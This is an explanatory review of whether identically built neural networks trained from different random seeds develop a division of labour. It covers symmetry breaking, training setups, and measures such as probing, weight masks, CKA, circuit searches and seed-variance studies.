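# Functional specialisation in identical neural networks: what random seeds do and what drives a division of labour

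## What does it mean for identical networks to specialise?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers from examples. Two networks share an architecture when they have the same parts, wired in the same way. They rarely start with the same numbers, though, because the training program draws the initial values at random. Functional specialisation is a systematic division of labour in which different parts of a system serve different functions. The question is whether a different random start is enough to produce it in networks that are otherwise the same.

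Two identical networks trained separately on the same task usually learn similar functions, and the remaining differences between them do not form a division of labour. Specialisation usually requires some coupling between the networks during training, or a difference imposed by the designer, such as separate objectives or inputs.

### Units, weights and training

The smallest part of a network is the unit. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the scheme most networks still follow. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function, written φ. A common choice of φ returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each connection has its own weight, which can be adjusted. Units are arranged in layers, and those between the input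 and the output are called "hidden" because the task does not specify what their units should compute.

A network with one hidden layer and a single output has the formula

f(x) = Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

Here x is the input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The list wᵢ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit i, and wᵢ·x is the weighted total that reaches it. The number aᵢ is the unit's outgoing weight, which sets how much the unit adds to the output.

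Training uses a score, called the loss, for how wrong the network is. Rumelhart and colleagues used half the squared difference between actual and desired output, summed over all the examples. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, computes the slopes again and repeats. The learning rate sets the step size.

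A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, but studies differ in which choices it covers. In *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of fifty training runs of small language models, the seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), it sets both for one group of image experiments but only the starting weights for the other experiments. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, also includes the random changes that many image-training programs make to their pictures, and treats everything else (architecture, data set, optimiser, settings) as the training configuration. "Identical networks with different seeds" are therefore networks trained with the same configuration but different random choices.

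### Interchangeable units

Much of the subject rests on the fact that swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output for any input. This is because the formula adds up the units' contributions, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. For example, suppose one hidden unit has incoming weights (1, 0.5) and outgoing weight 1, and another has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weight 3. On the input (2, 1), their totals are 2.5 and 1, and the output is 1 × 2.5 + 3 × 1 = 5.5. After the swap, the output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2.5, which is still 5.5.

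Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states this permutation symmetry for a hidden layer of any width. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. A unit's position in its layer is therefore arbitrary, and a difference in behaviour between the fifth units of two networks is no evidence that the networks do different things.

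If the units are interchangeable, something has to make them different, and gradient descent alone cannot do it. For one training example with desired output y and loss ½(f(x) − y)², the slopes are

for wᵢ: (f(x) − y) · aᵢ · φ′(wᵢ·x) · x

for aᵢ: (f(x) − y) · φ(wᵢ·x)

where φ′ is the slope of φ, equal to 1 when the total is positive and 0 when it is negative. The error f(x) − y and the input x are common to all the units. Unit i enters only through its own weights. So if two units have the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weight, both formulas give them the same numbers. They take the same step, are still equal afterwards, and the argument applies again to the next step and to every one after it.

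For example, suppose both units start with incoming weights (1, 0.5) and outgoing weight 1, and the network trains on the input (1, 2) with desired output 5 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each unit's total is 2, so the output is 4 and the error is −1. After one step, both units have incoming weights (1.1, 0.7) and outgoing weight 1.2. The output is now 6, which is too high, so the next step lowers both units' weights to (0.98, 0.46) incoming and 0.95 outgoing. The weights change at each step, but the two units stay identical.

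If the second unit starts with an outgoing weight of 0.5 instead, the two units differ after one step. The output is 3, the error is −2, and the incoming weights become (1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.7). Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) give the general condition in *Beyond Signal Propagation*. Units stay interchangeable only if both their incoming and outgoing connections match, so units that compute the same thing still diverge if their outgoing connections differ. Unequal incoming weights can separate units further. A unit with incoming weights (1, −1) has a total of −1 on the input (1, 2), so φ returns zero and the unit's weights stay the same on an example that changes the other unit's weights.

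The textbook chapter *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, from Dive into Deep Learning, tests this on a layer of 16 units. The largest difference between any two units' gradients is 0.00 when all the weights start at the same value, and between 0.09 and 0.21, depending on the software, when they start at random values. Rumelhart and colleagues had earlier given the remedy: "To break symmetry we start with small random weights."

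Random starting weights are the usual way to break the symmetry, though any source of noise may work. Blumenfeld and colleagues built an image classifier with almost all its weights starting at zero, so that every unit in a layer began as a copy of the others. In a deterministic run, it reached 24.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary graphics hardware adds numbers in a varying order and so rounds them slightly differently each time. This rounding noise was enough for the same network to reach 95.37%, compared with 95.40% for conventional random weights.

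Random weights let units diverge, but divergence does not by itself give them separate roles. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) argues that permutation symmetry tends to draw units back towards being copies of one another. Rival theories try to explain when divergence turns into specialisation.

### Specialisation and chance difference

Any two networks with different seeds will differ somewhere, so a difference alone doesn't show that they have specialised. For example, four networks that name the object in a photograph could be tested on 500 photographs of animals and 500 of vehicles.

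| Network | Animals right (of 500) | Vehicles right (of 500) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 300 | 780 |
| B | 300 | 480 | 780 |
| C | 390 | 390 | 780 |
| D | 390 | 390 | 780 |

Suppose also that A and B are both right on 600 photographs and both wrong on 40, and that exactly one of them is right on the other 360. Suppose the same three figures hold for C and D. The two pairs now match on every overall number. But A and B have divided the work between them, while C and D show only a chance difference, meaning one that follows no division of labour. For example, C might get a dark photograph of a cat wrong, and D an oddly cropped lorry. Only breaking the results down by kind of input can distinguish the two cases, and choosing that breakdown is a large part of what makes specialisation hard to measure.

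The pattern must also hold on new photographs. If A's lead on animals vanished on a second test set, it would have been a chance difference. A doesn't have to lead on animals in every training run, though, and with new seeds B might lead instead. When the parts start out interchangeable, chance can determine which part gets which job, even if something else causes the division into two jobs.

A lopsided system can also be mistaken for a specialised one. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained pairs of language-model agents on a cooperative cooking game and found that in one kitchen layout the team scored well because one agent did all the work while its partner idled. Rinaldo, Friedman and colleagues (2024), in *Left/Right brain, human motor control and the implications for robotics*, found a similar problem in two-sided controllers for a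 simulated arm, where in larger models one half tended to take over and the weights of the other shrank to zero. The parts of these systems differ, but they do not divide the labour, because the idle part performs no function.

### Units, modules and whole networks

Specialisation can occur between single units, between modules (groups of units within a network) or between whole networks. Rumelhart and colleagues reported a case of specialisation between units in 1986. Their network learned to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its centre, using just two hidden units, after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. The two units ended up with the same pattern of weights but opposite signs. For every asymmetrical row, one of them switched on and blocked the answer "symmetrical", so each unit detected the asymmetrical rows that the other missed.

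Definitions of specialisation vary at this level. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines a network as specialised when one unit accounts for everything to do with a feature of the data and the others stay inactive. Its two-unit example has only one feature to learn, so in the specialised outcome one unit learns it and the other stays inactive. This definition is sensible for asking whether units share a job or leave it to one of them, but a division of labour needs a second feature for the second unit to learn.

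Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, distinguish structural from functional modularity. A network is structurally modular if its connections are dense within each module and sparse between modules. It is functionally modular if the modules do distinct jobs. Their test system has two modules and a task that depends on two handwritten digits. Each module could read one digit and pass the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. The task does not require this arrangement, and Béna and Goodman found that structural modularity does not in general guarantee it.

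Finding specialisation at one level, such as between units, does not establish it at another, such as between networks. If two copies of the mirror detector are trained from different seeds, each copy may divide the task perfectly between its two units while both copies compute exactly the same function. The first unit in one copy may do the job of the second unit in the other, but by permutation symmetry the order of the units does not affect the function.

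### Three ways to train a pair

What two networks can become to each other depends on what enters their gradients. Suppose they output f₁ and f₂ and the desired output is y. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, write the two basic objectives for networks whose outputs someone will average:

apart on the same task: ½[L(f₁, y) + L(f₂, y)]

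together on a shared loss: L(½(f₁ + f₂), y)

If the target y is 5 and the networks output 3 and 7, training them separately raises the first output and lowers the second. The shared loss depends only on their average, which is already 5, so the loss is zero and neither network changes.

When the networks train apart, f₂ never appears in the gradient for the first network, so nothing in its training can push it to leave the vehicles to its partner. A split could come only from the random draw of weights and data, and the evidence is that such draws mostly produce scatter. Jordan found that in standard image training, a network's error on one picture barely predicts its errors on others. *PolyPythias* reports highly consistent training across seeds, with a few outlying runs. There are exceptions, though. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models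 under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that separately trained language models give to the next word or word fragment. The models became more alike early in training, then moved sharply apart, then slowly came together again, but the smaller models never completed that last phase.

A shared loss couples the networks, which makes a division of labour possible but not necessarily likely. The outputs 3 and 7 show one way it can fail. Jeffares and colleagues found that jointly trained networks shift their outputs in opposite directions, so that the shifts cancel in the average. This makes the networks look diverse, but none does anything useful that the others cannot, and the apparent diversity does not carry over to new data. On ImageNet, a large photograph-classification benchmark, five networks of one standard type reached 62.74% accuracy when trained jointly and 68.10%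 when trained separately. Rinaldo and colleagues also saw little specialisation when they trained both halves of their arm controller on one shared loss.

Mao and Perrault got a better result from coupling, in a game where some agents must clean a river while others eat apples. Agents with a common team reward split into cleaners and eaters without being assigned roles. Each agent had its own small set of trainable weights on top of a shared language model. When all the agents used a single set, the conflicting demands of the two roles averaged out and the agents drifted towards identical behaviour. The agents also did not cooperate when the task did not need it, as in the kitchen task with the idle agent.

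The remaining option is to train the networks separately on different objectives, which builds in the division of labour from the start. In *Deep learning in a bilateral brain with hemispheric specialisation*, Rajagopalan, Rawlinson and colleagues (2022) trained one network to sort photographs into 100 fine classes and another of the same design to sort them into 20 coarse ones, then joined them as the two halves of a larger network. A design can also mix the settings. In a second version of the arm controller, Rinaldo and colleagues trained both halves at the same time but gave each its own loss, one favouring efficient movement and the other a steady position. Each half then did better than the other at the task that suited its loss.

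Different inputs can make identical networks take on different roles, just as different objectives can. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025), a review of networks built from repeated identical modules, describes a system by Pedersen and Risi in which the modules specialised mainly because each received a different part of the input. When the inputs were shuffled, the modules exchanged roles and the system kept working.

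## How is functional specialisation measured?

Researchers can compare two separate networks by their answers, as in the example of animals and vehicles. A module inside a network usually gives no answer of its own, so researchers have to study its connections, its activity or the effect of removing it. These methods can give different results for the same module.

### Structural modularity

Structural modularity, written Q, measures how far a network's connections fall within groups of units, compared with a randomly wired network. Béna and Goodman use a version for connections that have a direction:

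Q = (1/M) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ) δᵢⱼ

M is the total number of connections. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if unit i sends a connection to unit j, and 0 otherwise. Pᵢⱼ is the expected number of connections from unit i to unit j if the wiring were random but every unit kept its own number of outgoing and incoming connections. It equals the number of outgoing connections of unit i times the number of incoming connections of unit j, divided by M. δᵢⱼ is 1 if both units belong to the same group, and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a group count.

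Their network has two modules of n units each. Every unit connects to all the units in its own module, including itself. Between the modules, only a fraction p of the n² possible connections exists in each direction. Q then follows in five steps:

1. Each module has n² internal connections, and pn² connections run each way between the modules, so M = 2n² + 2pn² = 2n²(1 + p).
2. A unit sends n connections within its module and about pn to the other module, which makes n(1 + p). It receives the same number.
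3. For any pair of units, P is therefore n(1 + p) × n(1 + p) ÷ 2n²(1 + p), which is (1 + p)/2.
4. There are 2n² pairs within modules, and A is 1 for all of them. The sum is 2n² × (1 − (1 + p)/2) = n²(1 − p).
5. Dividing by M gives Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)).

Q is 0 when p is 1, because the two modules are then one fully connected network. It approaches ½ as p approaches 0, and it cannot reach 1 because even random wiring would put half of the connections inside the two equal groups.

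Near the top of this scale, two networks with nearly the same Q can differ greatly in how much their modules communicate. Q rises above 0.4 once p falls below one in nine. With 25 units per module, there are 625 possible connections between the modules in each direction, and every network with 1 to 69 of them each way has a Q between 0.4 and 0.5.

Q also depends only on which connections exist. In Béna and Goodman's networks the designer fixes the wiring, so Q is the same before and after training, even though the modules do nothing useful beforehand. Two almost unconnected modules that both see both digits could each learn to recognise both. Conversely, a densely wired network can divide its work through the strengths of its connections. Béna and Goodman cite studies that found functional groups without modular wiring, and they acknowledge that measuring only their two built-in modules could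 miss specialised groups spread across both.

### Probing, ablation and correlation

Béna and Goodman measured function directly using their two-digit task, in which each module needs to recognise only one digit. The correct answer is one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. After training, they froze the weights and measured in three ways how strongly each module was linked to each digit.

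In the probing test, a new classifier was trained to name one of the digits from the activity of a single module. A module that specialises in the first digit should give high accuracy on that digit and low accuracy on the second. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

In the ablation test, a classifier was trained to name the digits from the activity of both modules together. One module was then blanked out, and the drop in accuracy was measured for each digit. A module counts as specialised if blanking it out badly damages recognition of one digit but not the other.

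The correlation measure needs no classifier. Béna and Goodman took pairs of examples that shared one digit, such as a 3 in first place, while the other digit varied, and correlated a module's activity on the two examples. If the activity stays similar whenever the first digit is the same, the module responds mainly to that digit. The baseline is the average correlation over all pairs of examples.

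Each measure has its own baseline b, the value to expect if the module has no link to the digit. To put the measures on one scale, Béna and Goodman convert each raw score M to

(M − b)/(1 − b)

which is 0 for no link and 1 for a perfect one. They then subtract the second digit's corrected score from the first digit's. This difference is F0 for one module and F1 for the other, and it runs from 1 (only the first digit) to −1 (only the second). The index for the whole network is

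F = |F0 − F1|/2

For example, suppose probes on one module reach an accuracy of 0.91 on the first digit and 0.28 on the second, with chance at 0.10. The corrected scores are 0.81/0.90 = 0.9 and 0.18/0.90 = 0.2, so F0 = 0.7. The value of F then depends on the other module:

| Other module | Its corrected scores | F1 | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 0.2 and 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Reads both digits equally well | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.35 |
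| Idle | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Same preference | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

The last row is right, since two modules that prefer the same digit have not divided the work. But F is the same whether a module's partner is idle or reads both digits. Two modules with weak, opposite preferences of 0.35 and −0.35 would also give 0.35. F is therefore hard to interpret without F0 and F1.

F can also detect only a division between functions that the researcher chose to test. In some of Béna and Goodman's networks, one module made nearly all the final decisions while the other supplied it with context. The deciding module had to know both digits, so the index was low. Béna and Goodman point out that deciding and supplying context are arguably specialised roles too, but their measures do not detect them.

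### Learned weight masks

Béna and Goodman examine what a given module does, whereas Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, search for the weights that perform a given function. They search for weights rather than units because two functions can share a unit but use different connections.

Researchers first train a network and freeze its weights. They then choose a target function, such as solving the addition problems in a mixed set of addition and multiplication problems. Each weight starts with a 0.9 probability of staying in the network. At each step, the program draws a mask of ones and zeros from these probabilities, removes the weights marked zero, runs the network on the target function and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. A penalty for keeping weights lowers the probability of any weight that the function does not need. Finally,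 the weights with a probability above 0.5 form the subnetwork for that function.

Csordás and colleagues test whether a network specialises, meaning it uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses weights when it performs the same function twice. They measure how far two masks overlap, but rely mainly on accuracy, because nobody knows how much overlap to expect. If a mask trained on one function fails on another, the second function needs weights that the mask left out. They also invert the mask, deleting the weights it had kept, to see whether the second function still works without them.

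In one experiment, a network added or multiplied two numbers, using the same input and output units for both operations. In another, it did two separate additions, each with its own inputs and outputs. All arithmetic was modulo 100, so guessing would be right about 1% of the time. These are the accuracies for a feedforward network, one that passes its input straight through from the first layer to the last:

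| Weights kept | Addition | Multiplication | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mask for addition, or for the first sum | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| All except that mask | 13% | 69% | 20% | 94% |
| Mask for multiplication, or for the second sum | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All except that mask | 20% | 17% | 92% | 21% |

Addition and multiplication used partly separate weights. The weights kept by each mask performed only that mask's operation, but deleting the multiplication weights also ruined addition. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the two operations shared many weights, especially in the input and output layers.

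The two sums were much more separate, although they are the same function, so the network had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues checked that their method could detect sharing by copying one sum's input and output weights to the other, which made the two sums indistinguishable within the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. They conclude that ordinary networks tend to specialise but not to reuse weights, and that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. Finding separate weights is therefore weak evidence that two functions differ.

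They found class-specific weights in image classifiers too. When they deleted the weights that only one CIFAR-10 class needed, accuracy on that class fell by 40 to 60% in a small network, while accuracy on the other classes changed little. Without the aeroplane weights, the network often confused aeroplanes with birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

### Comparing representations with CKA

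Masks and probes examine one network at a time. To compare two networks, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced as a way to match up layers in networks trained from different seeds. Both networks process the same examples. Table X records the activity of one network's layer, with a row for each example and a column for each unit, and table Y does the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

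CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is computed by multiplying the activities of two units, one from each network, on every example and adding up the products. It is far from zero when the two activities rise and fall together or in opposition. The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The whole formula gives 1 for identical representations and 0 when no unit in one network is correlated with any unit in the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator also measures whether the two networks represent the same pairs of examples as similar.

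Suppose the examples are a cat by day, a cat at night, a lorry by day and a lorry at night. Network A has an animal unit with activities (1, 1, −1, −1) and a daylight unit with activities (1, −1, 1, −1). If network B has the same units in the opposite order, the CKA between A and B is 1. Suppose network C has only the animal unit. The numerator for A and C is then 4² + 0² = 16 and the denominator is √32 × 4 ≈ 22.6, so their CKA is 0.71. The CKA between C and a network with only the daylight unit is 0.

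CKA is unaffected by reordering the units, multiplying all the activities by the same number or rotating the whole representation. It must be unaffected by reordering because of permutation symmetry. But CKA does change if some directions are stretched more than others. If network E matches A except that its animal unit is three times as active, their CKA is 0.78, even though both carry the same information.

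Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a score that some reversible linear changes can alter. They prove that a score unaffected by all such changes cannot distinguish between representations once the layers have at least as many units as there are examples, provided none of the examples are redundant. They also argue that the strongest directions in a network's activity are meaningful because they are similar across seeds.

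CKA cannot show that two networks do the same thing. Two copies of network A could have different outgoing weights, so that one classifies the animal and the other the time of day. Their hidden layers would have a CKA of 1, but their outputs would be unrelated. A low CKA does not show that the functions differ either, since the next layer of network E could undo the difference by dividing the animal signal by three. Because CKA is a single number, it also cannot distinguish a division of labour from a chance difference.

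CKA is also hard to estimate well. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that CKA can be high even between unrelated random representances when there are many units and few examples, because each example's similarity to itself is then much larger than its similarity to the others in both networks. A corrected version removes most of the error. However, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) that no estimator of CKA is completely unbiased, and they propose a related distance that has an unbiased estimator.

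According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), randomly sampling units causes an error that shrinks as the sample grows, but a biased sample gives the wrong value however large it is. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calibrates similarity scores against the scores that unrelated representations would give, including when a researcher reports only the best match among many pairs of layers.

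### Where the measures mislead

A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose a hidden unit encodes the second digit perfectly but has an outgoing weight of zero. A probe would read the digit from that unit with full accuracy, yet removing the unit would not change any of the network's answers. Béna and Goodman borrow a comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, who note that watching a speedometer reveals a car's speed but not what makes the car move.

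Their ablation and correlation measures share this problem with their probing measure. The ablation measure relies on a newly trained classifier, so it shows which module that classifier depends on, not which module the network's own output depends on. The correlation measure uses only activity. The three measures gave similar trends in their experiments, which is reassuring, but all three could be wrong in the same way. Removing a module and checking how the network's own output changes would test more directly whether the network uses that module.

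Zhou and colleagues showed in 2019 that training a mask on a network with random, untrained weights can produce a subnetwork that performs a task reasonably well. Mask training can therefore create a function by selecting weights, so finding a subnetwork that performs a task does not prove that the original network used it for that task.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether masking makes a network switch to a new method by masking only the early or only the late layers of a trained network. If the masked layers had switched, they should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only a little in almost every case. The exception was a very large feedforward network on the two sums with its early layers masked, though accuracy fell only a little in a smaller version. Repeated mask training on the same network also produced masks that overlapped by 93% on average. These results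 are good evidence that most of their networks did not switch methods, though training masks on untrained copies would have given a clearer baseline.

Ablating one part at a time can miss functions that several parts can perform. If both modules recognise the first digit and the output can use either, removing each module in turn changes nothing, and a researcher would conclude that neither was needed. Csordás and colleagues saw a sign of this redundancy in the task with two sums. When they deleted one sum's weights from the hidden layers but left the input and output layers intact, the network still got that sum right about 90% of the time.

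Béna and Goodman warn that even a double dissociation can be misleading. In a double dissociation, damage to one part impairs only one ability, and damage to another part impairs only a different one. Neuroscientists have long treated this pattern as strong evidence of specialisation.

### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different structures imply different functions. They gave five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, a copying task. The model reads a sequence of words such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. The task stays the same, but the words come from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four.

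For each kind of input, a search program looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that is enough to do the task. The program replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from a scrambled prompt, in which the repeated words no longer match. If the model's output barely changes, the program drops the connection. Three searches for each of the five kinds of input in each of the five models gave 75 circuits.

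The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits for different bands. The gap was small in every model, but statistically reliable.

The functions did not differ in the same way, since connections found for only one kind of input also helped on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five kinds of input and added those found for only one. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own kind of input and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other kinds was 81% to 97% of the gain on the connections' own kind. In the four larger models, connections found for at least three of the five kinds recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

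They also copied a model's internal activity from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the bands matched. The activity contained information about word frequency, confined to at most a few dozen dimensions, but there was no sign that the models used a separate mechanism for each band.

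Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization" and attribute it to redundancy. When several routes can do the same job, the search has to keep some and drop others, and small differences in the input can change which ones it keeps. Around 90% of the connections found for only one band appeared in just one of the three searches for that band.

Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, not just the connections the search picked out. Keeping these extra connections raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points, so the practice can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

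The study does not rule out weak specialisation. The extra connections helped their own band slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage was not significant under two other ablation methods, but those methods reduced accuracy, sometimes to near chance, which makes a small effect harder to detect. The study did not test for specialisation at particular positions in the text or among features within a component. A second task, choosing between "is" and "are", gave broadly the same result.

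The tests can detect real specialisation, however. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small models, identical except for their seeds, to follow two rules. The first word of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of those, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In these six, circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

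## Do separately trained copies give different answers?

Two copies that train separately do not affect each other's gradients, so their outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and each copy's seed determines its draw.

Suppose training can end in either of two solutions, X and Y, with equal probability. A pair of separately trained copies is then equally likely to end up as XX, XY, YX or YY, so half of all pairs contain one of each. The copies in a mixed pair differ by chance, though the pair may look like a division of labour. More generally, if X has probability p, the share of mixed pairs is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds ½. In the two-rule experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues, seven of the ten small models learned both rules. If the true success rate is 0.7, 42% of pairs would combine a success with a failure, even though the models never interact.

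If training created a division of labour, it could produce more mixed pairs than this formula predicts, up to 100%, because one network learning X would make the other more likely to learn Y. Separate training cannot do this, because the second copy's chance of learning Y is the same whatever the first copy has learned. A researcher could train many copies and keep one of each kind, but the division of labour would then come from the selection rather than the training.

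The argument leaves open how varied the outcomes are. If nearly every run ends in the same solution, copies will hardly differ at all.

### Errors across 60,000 runs

Jordan measured this variation in a standard image classifier, a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths. After the longest training, 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart.

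That gap is only weak evidence that some seeds produce better networks. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that scored highest on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

The same seems to be true of individual images. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If a run's mistakes on different images are independent, its test score is the result of n biased coin flips, one per image, and the variance of the score is

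(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. The small excess in variance reflects real differences in quality between the networks, which would have a standard deviation of about 0.033 points on unlimited new images.

For example, in one pair of images, 36.2% of the 60,000 runs got the first image right and 60.7% got the second right. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs should get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%, and the difference is not statistically significant.

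Stable specialisation by category would produce correlated errors instead. Consider the earlier example of network A, which got 96% of animals and 60% of vehicles right, and network B, which had the opposite strengths. If half of all seeds produced an A and half a B, every photograph would be right in 78% of runs. But a run that got one animal right would more probably be an A, and so would more probably get the next animal right too:

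| Two photographs | Both right, if errors are independent | Both right, with half A and half B |
|---|---|---|
| Both animals, or both vehicles | 60.8% | 64.1% |
| One animal and one vehicle | 60.8% | 57.6% |

This test can detect any strong grouping without the researcher guessing the categories in advance, because such a grouping would leave some pairs of images correlated. Among the almost 50 million pairs in CIFAR-10's test set, Jordan found only five that departed from independence by more than 2%.

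Jordan's results rule out strong specialisation by category in this setting, but not weak specialisation. If the A and B networks differed by 10 points on each category instead of 36, pairs of images would depart from independence by only 0.25 points. The spread in overall accuracy would also barely change, because gains on animals would offset losses on vehicles.

They also apply only to networks that have finished training. After four passes through the data, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points, compared with 0.22 under independence, and runs that did well on one half of the test images tended to do well on the other. This suggests that some partly trained networks were better overall, not that they specialised in different images.

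A seed also does not appear to carry a particular role. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit in the starting weights produces as much variation between runs as changing the seed. Jordan repeated the experiment and got the same result when training was long enough. Training amplifies tiny differences, and almost any disturbance leads to another draw from the same distribution.

### Disagreement and test error

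Two networks can make independent errors and still often fail on the same images, because some images are hard for nearly every run. The disagreement rate, the share of test examples on which two networks give different answers, helps to show how much their mistakes overlap.

Jordan's networks had a mean error of 5.58%. Two networks with that error could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 11.2% of images. They would reach the maximum, twice the error rate, if they never failed on the same image, which is how an ideal pair of specialists would behave.

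Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate is usually close to the test error. With an error of 5.58%, two networks would be expected to disagree on about 5.6% of images, near the middle of the possible range. At least half of each network's mistakes would then fall on images that the other also gets wrong, so both would fail on at least 2.8% of images. If the mistakes fell on images at random, both would fail on only about 0.3%.

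Jiang and colleagues explain the result through calibration. Imagine an ensemble of all the networks that a training procedure could produce, with one vote each. The ensemble is calibrated if its votes match the true frequencies, so that 70% of the images that 70% of the networks call a cat really are cats. The equality then follows. Take a task with two classes, cats and dogs, and consider only the images that 70% of the networks call a cat:

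1. Two randomly chosen networks disagree if one answers "cat" and the other "dog". The probability is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.
2. By calibration, 70% of these images show cats, and 30% of the networks are wrong about them. The other 30% show dogs, and 70% of the networks are wrong about those. The average error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

For any vote share q, both quantities are 2q(1 − q). Since they match at every q, they also match over the whole test set. In effect, the correct label behaves like the vote of one more network. Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to any number of classes but do not explain why ensembles of neural networks are calibrated.

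They also tested which source of randomness matters. These are their averages for an 18-layer image classifier that learned from only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which is why the error is so high:

| What differed between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights and training images | 33.6% | 34.8% |

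Copies trained on the same images disagreed slightly less than expected from their error rate. In the wider set of experiments, the error rate of such copies was typically 1 to 1.3 times their disagreement rate, so an error rate of 5.58% would correspond to a disagreement rate of roughly 4.3 to 5.6%.

Calibration also explains why test scores vary between seeds. Jordan proves that for a calibrated two-class task with n test examples, the variance of the test score is approximately the error rate divided by 2n, as long as the networks barely differ in true quality. The formula closely predicted the spread on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, so a division of labour isn't needed to explain it.

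Averaging the answers of two copies can still raise accuracy, because their scattered mistakes partly cancel. So a gain from combining two networks is not evidence that they have specialised.

### The order of learning

Specialists might also learn different things first. *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) looked for such differences by recording which images each network got right throughout training. Its main experiment used 27 networks of one standard design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet.

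Before training, a few networks got each image right by luck. After a few passes through the data, nearly all the networks got a small group of images right, and nearly all got the rest wrong. As training continued, images moved from the second group to the first, and most moved quickly. If half the networks had been learning animals first and the other half vehicles, there would have been many images that only about half of them got right.

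Hacohen and colleagues then scored each image by how early the networks learned it. The scores from two separate groups of 13 networks correlated at 0.99. However, averaging over 13 networks would hide specialists if both groups contained the same mix of them. The split between images that nearly all networks get right and images that nearly all get wrong is stronger evidence against specialisation, because it compares individual networks.

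Even networks with different architectures learned images in a similar order. The correlation between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and much less accurate design, was 0.87. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

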